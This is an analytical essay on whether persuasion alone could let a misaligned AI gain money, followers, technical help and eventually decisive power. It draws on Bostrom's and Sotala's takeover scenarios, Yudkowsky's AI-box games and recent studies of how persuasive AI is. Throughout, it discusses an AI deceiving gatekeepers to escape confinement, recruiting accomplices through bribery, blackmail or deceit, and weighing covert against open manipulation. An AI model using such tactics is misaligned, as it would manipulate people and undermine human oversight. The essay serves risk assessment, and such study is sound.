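# Whether social manipulation alone could take a misaligned AI to decisive power

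## The claim that persuasion can be converted into every other kind of power

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It would start out as software running on other people's computers, so anyone who thinks it could take over the world has to explain how it would gain control of anything outside those computers. One long-standing explanation is that the AI could start with a single overwhelming ability and use it to gain the others it needed.

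Social manipulation is a natural candidate for the starting ability. It means getting people to believe or do things through communication, by honest argument or by deceit. People already own the money, run the data centers, hold the political offices and guard the weapons, so an AI that could win them over would not have to create these resources itself. Conversion means using one kind of power to obtain another, as when someone persuades donors to give money and then buys computing power with it.

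Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. The book examines how a machine far more intelligent than humans might come about and what it could do. Its chapter on "cognitive superpowers" treats social manipulation as one source of power among several, and makes a more limited claim about conversion than the argument above.

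### The six superpowers

Bostrom wanted to describe a machine's abilities without relying on human test scores. He pointed out that if we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore listed six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. A system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding superpower.

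| Superpower | Skills involved | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modeling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit human support, talk its way out of confinement, sway states and organizations |
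| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escape confinement; take computing power, money, infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Create weapons, surveillance systems and space colonies |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Earn money for influence, services and hardware |

The tasks that fall under social manipulation differ greatly in size. A "boxed" AI, one that its developers keep on an isolated computer, may need to persuade only one or two gatekeepers to let it out. Changing a state's policy requires persuading many people, some of whom have the job of stopping the others from making mistakes. An AI that could persuade its gatekeepers might still fail to change a state's policy.

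Persuasion plays a supporting role in Bostrom's own takeover story. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it quickly acquires all six superpowers. It then prepares in secret before acting openly, perhaps by striking at humanity with a new weapon. During the secret preparation, it might talk its way onto the Internet or persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", but by then it could also hack its way out or hire people.

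Bostrom's more detailed version, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, requires even less persuasion. The AI works out how to design proteins that do a chosen job and emails DNA orders to commercial laboratories. It then finds one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the vials they send back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom notes that finding a gullible helper takes only human skill, and thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

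One accomplice is enough there only because the AI has already solved the scientific problem. Without the technology research superpower, the accomplice's vials would be useless. An AI that could only persuade would need far more accomplices, and they would have to be people who already possess force or industry.

Bostrom says it "is not clear" whether an AI could have one superpower and lack the rest. He suspects that building a machine with any one of the six is an "AI-complete" problem, meaning one as hard as building a general intelligence. His two examples of lopsided systems are a large collective of human-like minds that is highly productive but strategically inept, and an engineering AI that can only design molecular devices. He gives no example of an AI that can only persuade.

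### What Bostrom says about gaining one superpower from another

Bostrom is firmest about conversion in the case of intelligence amplification. An AI that can make itself smarter can use the gain to develop whatever intellectual skills it lacks, including social skills. He also says that a system with the strategizing superpower might devise a plan that eventually raises its intelligence, for instance by making itself the system that human programmers choose to work on. He later says that "various subsets" of the superpowers could be used to obtain all six, such as intelligence amplification alone, or strategizing together with social manipulation.

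Bostrom's examples do not include social manipulation by itself. The pairing makes sense, because persuasion gets other people to act but does not tell the persuader which people to approach, what to ask of them or in what order. His remark is also conditional, because he is discussing an AI that has no competing agents and can plan its development undisturbed. An AI that works through people would rarely be in that position, since some of the people it approached would have goals of their own and others would report the approach.

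The broader claim appears in a discussion that the researcher Katja Grace led in November 2014 for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. A commenter on her post *Superintelligence 8* (2014) grants that intelligence amplification looks like the most important superpower but denies that it is the only sufficient one. The commenter argues that an AI with superpower-level social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. The commenter adds that an AI could probably achieve the same result with an ordinary human's social skill and a lot of money, which it could get through productive work or hacking. All of this would take only "basic-human-level strategy", according to the commenter, so of the two abilities Bostrom pairs, strategizing and persuasion, only persuasion would need to be extraordinary.

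The comment is plausible up to a point, but having researchers who agree to help is not itself a superpower, since many companies have a research staff. The argument works only if the researchers can make the AI much more intelligent, in which case Bostrom's first route, through intelligence amplification, applies. If they cannot, the AI has gained a useful team but is still far from outmatching the world in technology or hacking. Converting persuasion into technical power could therefore mean either acquiring some technical capacity through other people or acquiring the technical superpower. Evidence for the first is much easier to find.

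The alternative route in the comment is money plus ordinary social skill. Laboratories already recruit AI researchers this way, with salaries and ordinary recruiters. If that is enough, an AI doesn't need extraordinary persuasion at this step, and persuasion matters mainly as one of several ways to get the money.

Another exchange in the same discussion, about money rather than persuasion, raises a difficulty for every kind of conversion. One participant worried about a trading AI that accumulated trillions of dollars and used them to buy influence. Another replied that governments would close the electronic markets before they let a single trader become so dominant. A third said that trading might bring in some billions, but that the AI would have to buy and run companies to go further. In both replies, early success makes further success harder to get by the same means, because other people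 respond to it or because the next stage requires a different skill.

### How much depends on the definition

Near the end of the chapter, Bostrom uses two standards for what counts as a superpower. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the AI's ability must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, its skill must be high compared with that of the relevant other agents (rival strategists, "influence targets" and computer security experts, respectively). Grace's summary of the chapter applies the civilization-wide standard to all six, which is simpler and much more demanding.

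The demanding version of the claim assumes an AI more persuasive than every advertiser, diplomat, preacher and spokesperson on Earth working together. No campaign to warn people about it could compete with its own. It could approach whoever controlled the resource it wanted, and no human adviser could talk that person out of agreeing. Such an AI could almost certainly convert persuasion into money, troops and laboratories, but saying so comes close to restating the assumption that it is irresistible.

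Even so, the guarantee is incomplete. Nobody can be persuaded to hand over something that does not exist yet, such as a working design for a new weapon. Even the best persuader may also fail with some people, since there may be requests that a given person would refuse from anyone. A participant in Grace's reading group imagined the superpower as the ability to study someone's online activity and work out what, "if anything", would persuade them, which leaves open that nothing would.

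Suppose instead that the AI is merely more persuasive than any human. This ability is often called superpersuasion, and it is the one that experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders can address. It would not automatically give the AI other kinds of power. The most persuasive people in history did not all become rich or powerful, and those who did usually had other advantages too. Whether such an AI could turn persuasion into money, and money into laboratories or armies, is an empirical question, and each conversion needs its own evidence.

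Bostrom's comparison with influence targets, read literally, sets a lower bar than either. A competent swindler meets it, since he is more skilled at manipulation than the people he swindles. But Bostrom also concludes that at most one agent at a time can possess a given superpower, and many swindlers meet this bar at once. He evidently means something much stronger, but he does not specify how much stronger.

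The word "intelligence" causes similar trouble. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an online essay on the book, distinguishes three meanings that Bostrom gives it: the ability to do most of the mental tasks humans can do, a single measurable quantity of mental power, and skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The essay rates an AI's chance of gaining all six superpowers as high on the first meaning and very low on the other two. It argues that even a superb planner would need to learn natural language and how people behave separately. A reader replied that a few underlying factors might explain success across many fields, so improving them would improve everything.

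That dispute concerns skills an AI develops itself. A persuasive AI can sometimes avoid having to develop a skill by recruiting people who already have it. It does not have to understand chip design if it has the loyalty of someone who does. But it then depends on people who can make mistakes, change their minds or deceive it about their progress.

### Three readings of "alone"

The claim that an AI could take power through persuasion alone can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading may provide no support for another.

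It may mean that persuasion is the AI's only unusual ability, and that the AI is otherwise as good as a competent human. Such an AI can keep accounts, write ordinary software, hire contractors and draw up a sensible plan. This is the reading that fits the comment about recruiting AI researchers, with its "basic-human-level strategy". It allows payments and contracts, because ordinary people use them.

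On a looser reading, persuasion only has to start the process. The AI talks someone into giving it money or access, then uses these to pay wages, offer bribes or threaten to reveal a secret. Money, secrets and force are forms of leverage, which is anything already held that makes an offer or threat credible. On this reading, the later stages of a takeover might depend very little on persuasion.

On the strictest reading, the AI must rely on persuasion alone at every step. It can influence people with words, images or sound, but it can't pay them, threaten them or have any other hold over them. The engineer works unpaid because the AI has convinced her of the cause, and the general gives the order for the same reason. Yudkowsky's helper, who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled", meets this standard only if fooled.

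The same case can therefore count for one reading and against another. A fraudster might talk investors out of a large sum and then use it to hire guards. This supports the idea that persuasion can start a process leading to physical force, but not the idea that persuasion could have obtained the guards without wages. Someone who defends the claim on the loose reading and then describes the AI as needing only words has switched to the other reading.

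### How much power would be enough

Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. He suggests that an actor with an extreme technological lead might get other nations to disarm voluntarily by persuading most of their populations with a superbly designed propaganda campaign for global unity. In this example, though, the persuader is using a lead it already has, and Bostrom does not suggest that it gained that lead through persuasion.

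An AI could do terrible harm without achieving world domination, as the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a major strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where catastrophic means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI that started a war and was destroyed in it could have had a major strategic advantage but never a decisive one.

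Sotala also questions whether the AI has to be superintelligent. People worry about superintelligence because they assume it includes the abilities a takeover requires, but an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and concentrates on three that could inflict major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How much of a capability is enough depends on the AI's surroundings. For example, a given skill at biological attack is less dangerous when the world has better biological defenses. The same presumably holds for manipulation, where the defenses include suspicious colleagues, audits and rules requiring two or more people to approve an important action.

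The case for persuasion is stronger if the AI only has to cause a catastrophe rather than gain lasting control. Sotala observes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. An AI that could persuade such a person might cause a catastrophe without first acquiring money, laboratories or an army. But the war would not put the AI in control, so evidence that persuasion can lead to a disaster is not evidence that it can lead to lasting control. Lasting control would require the AI to keep its power supply, hardware and human helpers going after the disaster.

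An AI might also settle for less than control of the world. Sotala argues that if several AIs exist, each has a reason to act before its rivals do, even with a poor chance of success. Some AIs may never need to escape confinement. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company comes to rely on an AI as a strategic adviser and lets it steer decisions on products and strategy. Sotala notes that a confined AI could be in control in practice if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by going against it. Its influence would then come from a record of useful advice rather than from skill at persuasion.

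### The chain and its logic

The claim describes a chain of three conversions. The AI first uses persuasion to gain money and followers. It then uses these to obtain technical help and the cooperation of organizations, which bring computing power and perhaps improvements to the AI itself. With this technical and organizational strength, it gains political command and, finally, physical control over weapons, factories and the energy supply. Each conversion requires people to give up more than the one before, from some of a donor's savings in the first to a government's independence in the last.

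Opinions differ on whether such a climb is likely to succeed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, points out that chat interfaces already give AI systems access to almost a billion people. It argues that revolutions are common, that people can engineer them to some degree, and that human dictators have seized power and kept it for life. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* takes its title from the computer security term for gaining access rights beyond those one was given. The essay holds that a sufficiently superior intelligence could probably do something similar in society. But it also doubts that any individual in history has risen so far so fast, and suggests that the climb may get harder as more of the world's assets are locked so that only certain people can access them.

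The dictators show that a person can come to command a state, which is the middle of the chain. They are weaker evidence for the end of it, since none of them came to command every state. They also had bodies, allies and often armed men to begin with.

The arithmetic of a chain is unforgiving. If all three conversions are necessary, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is

P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

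The chance that all three conversions succeed can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, and it is lower unless success at that one guarantees success at the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversion has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. A person could therefore think each step more likely than not and still have good reason to expect the sequence to fail.

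Success at the first step changes the probability of the second. An AI that has talked thousands of people out of their savings has shown that it is very persuasive. This is a reason to raise the estimate for the next step, but the thousands of potential witnesses it has created are a reason to lower it. Estimating each step independently and multiplying the results would miss both effects.

Alternative routes raise the chance of completing the whole chain. If an AI could complete each conversion in two independent ways, each with a 60 percent chance, both would fail only 16 percent of the time. Each conversion would then succeed 84 percent of the time, and the whole chain about 59 percent. Sotala makes this kind of argument about AI risk in general. He concedes to critics that the many details in a single takeover story make it less likely, but argues that a catastrophe needs only one of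 many possible stories to come true. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), an earlier post by Sotala, lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had gradually accumulated power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

The extra routes help more when they can fail separately. A single news story exposing the AI could end donations from a wealthy donor and from thousands of small ones on the same day. Earning the money through ordinary work under a false name is more independent of those appeals because it doesn't require anyone to believe in a cause, but it also relies much less on persuasion. Many of the routes that make a takeover more likely also rely less on persuasion, so they raise the odds for an AI with several abilities but do little for one that can only talk.

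## How persuasive AI is, and how long its effects last

How far an AI could get by talking alone depends on how persuasive it is and how long people stay persuaded. Researchers have recently measured both, mostly in typed conversations between strangers about politics or charity. Their results are evidence about whether AI has already reached superpersuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were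 talking to a person or to a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference from that control group in percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Background | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
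| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive. Even the most persuasive of the 275 people who competed against it in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points smaller than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

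AI therefore already meets the definition of superpersuasion for typed arguments about policy, but how far this extends to other kinds of persuasion is uncertain. The experiments included no experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, and the persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to convince. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that a stranger lacks. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations, whereas a bank manager or an army officer whom an AI tried to persuade could stop replying.

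### Why the AI won

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words. The AI started replying in less than a second and averaged 294 words.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to eliminate the AI's lead over the debaters in two ways. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that wrote at about the debaters' original speed and length. This version had no measurable lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

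The researchers think persuasiveness depends on how many factual claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims statistically accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

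The slowdown result is stronger evidence than the claim count, because the researchers controlled speed and length directly. The claim count result is a correlation with several possible explanations. Each claim might add a little, more claims might raise the odds of including one that a particular listener cares about, or a long list might simply look like a strong case.

The AI wins by supplying more material than a human can type, and nothing here suggests that it has found a secret weakness in human psychology. Its advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read that material. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, one of its average replies would take about two minutes to say aloud, so the advantage might shrink in a phone call or a meeting. All four experiments used text, so they don't show whether it would. Humans might not gain much from voice or video, though.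 Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which video made political messages only a little more persuasive, and in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening over video added nothing.

### How quickly the effects faded

In September 2026 the same researchers invited everyone back and got new ratings from 2,782 people in the three policy experiments, a median of 10 months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Many of the original participants did not return, but those who had talked with AI and those who had talked with humans returned at similar rates.

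It is impressive that a 14-minute chat with a stranger still had any effect after 10 months. The lasting effect also suggests that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But about 85 percent of the original effect was gone by then, and an AI trying to build a following would have to plan for that loss.

Studies that follow up sooner show more persistence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by over 100 experts, describes an experiment in which a short conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. The studies cover topics too different to combine into one curve, but their results are consistent with persuasion that lasts for weeks and mostly fades within a year.

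How much the fading matters depends on what the AI asks for. If someone sends money or connects a computer to the Internet, a change of heart the following month may come too late. But an engineer who is supposed to work for the AI for two years has to stay convinced the whole time. The AI could keep talking to the engineer, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or add to it.

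### Persuasion in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closer to testing repetition. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had people use it for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

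The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 percentage point of the vote, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation about 21 points.

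Part of the explanation is that users seldom received the hidden message. Forty percent of those meant to receive it never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

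Users exposed to the hidden campaign were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Open persuasion worked far better but was obvious. An AI trying to influence people without alerting anyone would therefore have to choose between a weak method and an obvious one.

The experiment doesn't cover everything a misaligned AI might try. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, which told it to be restrained, and didn't train it to be more persuasive. The chatbot also couldn't choose its targets, whereas an AI looking for one helpful system administrator could ignore everyone else and spend months on the most promising candidate. Even so, Bengio and colleagues give general reasons to expect persuasion to be harder outside the laboratory: reaching people often takes more resources than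 writing the message, mistakes have real consequences for the listener, and other people are arguing the opposite.

### Opinions, small gifts and costly commitments

To gain power through persuasion, an AI would have to get people to act, and changing their opinions only sometimes helps with that. Its first money might come from small gifts. Later, it would need people, such as an engineer who diverts computing power or an official who ignores the law, to take serious risks over a long period.

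Small gifts are the easiest to study. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 percent. The AI's lead was 14.7 percentage points, or about 15 pence per person, which would matter only at a very large scale. Some earlier accounts, such as Clark's in *Import AI 462*, give a lead of 10.8 points, but the current version of the paper gives the higher figure.

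About four and a half months later, the researchers gave these participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on the new decision.

An AI that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the models and strategies that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, though it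 still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. This suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do better to recruit sympathizers than to convert opponents, though it would first need to identify the sympathizers.

The effect was weaker when the request took effort. The same researchers asked participants to click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition. The AI conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they excluded one petition, on child poverty.

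A shopping experiment found a similar limit: chatbots changed which product people picked but did not detectably make them more willing to give up money for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had chatbots promote sponsored products. Even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored product, compared with 26.8 percent when the chatbot merely listed those products first. Participants could then take cash instead of the product. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the product, with no reliable difference between the persuasive chatbots and the others.

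People might agree to larger requests from an AI they have known longer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day test modeled on romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals spend weeks or months building emotional trust before asking for money. Participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and 46 percent complied with the AI's request, compared with 18 percent for the human's. This is some of the best evidence that an AI can use a relationship to get people to comply. But a week is short compared with the real scam, and complying with a task in a controlled study is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

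Other trials were longer or larger but measured feelings and habits instead of obedience. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people, in which users sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. According to the full account, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that acted as if they wanted a relationship raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people for five days and found that changes in how close they felt to a chatbot came more from repeated contact than from personal tailoring. An AI might therefore build attachment through daily contact alone, although wanting to talk to a chatbot is very different from being willing to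 break the law for it.

The experiments described here provide solid measurements of how persuasion affects opinions and small acts, but none asked anyone to hand over their savings, give up their career or commit a crime. Ethical limits make such tests unlikely, so evidence about major, lasting commitments has to come mainly from cases of human con artists and cult leaders.

### Is there a ceiling?

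These experiments tested existing models, while the takeover argument is about future ones. People who disagree about how persuasive an AI could become often have different degrees of persuasion in mind. A scale with five levels helps to separate them:

1. **Subhuman.** The AI is less persuasive than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson.
2. **Ordinary human.** It matches a friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at the local car dealership.
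3. **Charismatic leader.** It can give people entirely new goals, as the most persuasive figures in history did with some of their followers.
4. **Hypnotic.** It has a much stronger effect than any human. It might act as a personal charismatic leader to each of a great many people, or make individuals act out of character by means nobody understands.
5. **Arbitrary behavioral control.** It can make a person do anything the human body is capable of.

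Current AI is above the second level when it argues about policy in text. The experiments do not show that it has reached the third, because nobody in them adopted a new purpose in life. It is unclear how much reaching the third level depends on skill. Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal family depended heavily on their belief that he could heal their sick son, and other people at court resisted and eventually murdered him.

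The best argument for a ceiling on AI's persuasive power is that in a conversation, an AI learns only what the other person reveals and can respond only with words or sounds. Skill may not overcome these limits, just as a superb chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. Fine control over someone's behavior would probably require detailed knowledge of that person's brain, which a chat doesn't provide.

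People who know an AI model's internal settings can construct innocent-looking inputs that force it to give a particular output. Human brains might have similar flaws that an AI could exploit, but nobody has comparable access to a living brain.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the objection more bluntly. He is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way." This is a convincing argument against the fifth level, but a much weaker one against an AI that has months instead of ten words, can choose whom to approach and asks for something the person is already half inclined to do. A takeover by persuasion would need many people to make choices that seemed reasonable to them at the time, and con artists already get people to make such choices using ordinary words.

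Current trends do not point to a sudden jump in AI's persuasiveness. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add between 5 and 6 points. Training a model directly on whether it convinced people can add more.

### The AI-box experiments

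People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be safe on an isolated computer because its keeper could always refuse to let it out. In 2002 he set out to test this by offering to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the doubter as gatekeeper. He would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper held out. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean played for $20 in July, and both let him out.

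Yudkowsky wrote a set of rules after the second game, and says he had already been following the ones for the AI's side. The AI player could not offer the gatekeeper any real reward or trick them into typing the wrong words. The gatekeeper alone made the decision and could resist in any way except by ignoring the conversation. Neither player could reveal what they had said without the other's consent.

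Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. His overall record was three wins and two losses.

These games are weak evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out of any confinement, though some people treat them as proof. Only five were played, and because they were secret, no outsider can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. A human played the AI, and the gatekeepers knew they were releasing nothing dangerous, so by giving in they could lose money and pride but could not harm anyone else. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

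The rules also let the AI player offer things that persuasion alone could not provide. If a gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could say it had supplied one, and the game would treat the cure as real. An AI whose only unusual ability was persuasion could not supply that cure. Still, some people who were sure they would refuse gave in, so a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor safeguard on its own.

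## What millions of simultaneous conversations add

The professional canvassers who lost to AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had each held roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers. An AI that ran 10,000 copies of itself could hold that many in a quarter of an hour. At that scale, chats that each shift an opinion by a few points or raise a few pence might add up to a large effect. The copies could also tailor what they say to each listener, remember every exchange, test which approaches work and coordinate with one another. Researchers have measured some of these advantages, and most of the gains are smaller than people tend to assume.

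### Talking to everyone at once

Reaching a million people used to mean sending them all the same speech, advertisement or leaflet. AI can instead have a conversation with each of them, which seems to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Some participants instead only read a 200-word AI-written persuasive message. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) more than reading its message did, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52 percent) more.

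Some of the gain may come from the extra material that fits into a nine-minute conversation. The gain also may not hold everywhere, since PsyPost (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which interactive chats did no better than a single generic argument.

Running many conversations cheaply also makes small effects worth pursuing. The donation conversations lasted a median of 10 minutes, so a million of them would take 83 people a year of full-time work and cost about £2 million in wages at £12 an hour. The canvassers in that study raised 6.6p more per person than a neutral chat did, or £66,000 for a million people, so hiring them would lose money. An AI that raised 21.3p per person would make money as long as each conversation cost less than that to arrange and run.

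### Tailoring the message to the listener

Advertisers have long expected messages to work better when they fit the recipient, and early studies of AI supported this. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports studies with 1,788 people in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's personality or political views. PsyPost describes an experiment in which GPT-4 debated more persuasively when it had personal data about its opponent. It kept the same style but changed its arguments, for example when defending a universal basic income to people with different party loyalties.

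Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three ways to personalize persuasion. They told the model how the listener had rated the issue and why. They trained models on past conversations with the listeners' views and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive reply for a listener with those characteristics. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

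Personalization may have added so little because the models without personal data could still adapt to the listener. If someone objected to the cost of a policy, for example, the AI could address that objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing about people in advance, which is only one part of tailoring.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies of personalization may have conflicting results because they define it differently. Some use a person's existing preferences, and others use demographic facts. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

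A human campaign may be able to get most of the benefit of personalized messages with far fewer versions. MIT Sloan reports a study in which choosing political ads by a single attribute, such as party, made them up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the same ad. Finer targeting added little. A well-funded campaign could write an ad for each of the 96 combinations of three age groups, two sexes, four political leanings and four regions. If about a hundred audience profiles capture nearly all the benefit, an AI that writes a million individual messages gains almost nothing over that campaign. The figure of a hundred is a guess, but the evidence on targeting makes it reasonable to doubt that individual messages would add much.

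The best reason to expect more from personalization is that an AI could know far more than nine facts about someone. Jacob Teeny, who studies persuasion, thinks more precise information about people's values and preferences will make tailoring more effective, according to Kellogg Insight. For example, an advertiser might show a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film without knowing that this fan can't stand dragons. Most studies have tailored messages to one personality trait at a time, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that has read years of someone's private questions. Such knowledge would probably matter most when the AI was trying to get something from one particular person.

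### Remembering and testing

A canvasser forgets most of the people she meets, and her colleagues rarely hear about them. Copies of an AI could share a complete record of their conversations. One copy could then continue where another left off months earlier, and all the copies could learn from what had worked on other people.

There is little evidence so far that remembering an individual makes an AI more persuasive. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, one of the chatbots could access earlier chats, but tailoring contributed less to closeness than repeated contact. Memory has more obvious practical uses, such as keeping a false identity consistent or recalling who offered to help.

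Learning from many people may matter more. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reports the political scientist David Broockman's view that testing messages matters more than personalizing them. An AI with enough listeners could detect very small differences between messages. Suppose one way of asking for help succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 51 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 39,000 conversations with each version to have a good chance of telling them apart. A human canvasser would need several careers to hold that many conversations, but an AI holding a million at once could compare two dozen versions in a single round.

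Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured what an AI can gain from past conversations. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect across two open-source models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made that model at least as persuasive as one version of the far larger GPT-4o.

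The same method added only 0.63 points on average for leading commercial models, possibly because their 12 drafts were too similar to leave much choice. Training open-source models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect. The biggest gain from this data was about the same as the gain from telling a model to use facts and evidence.

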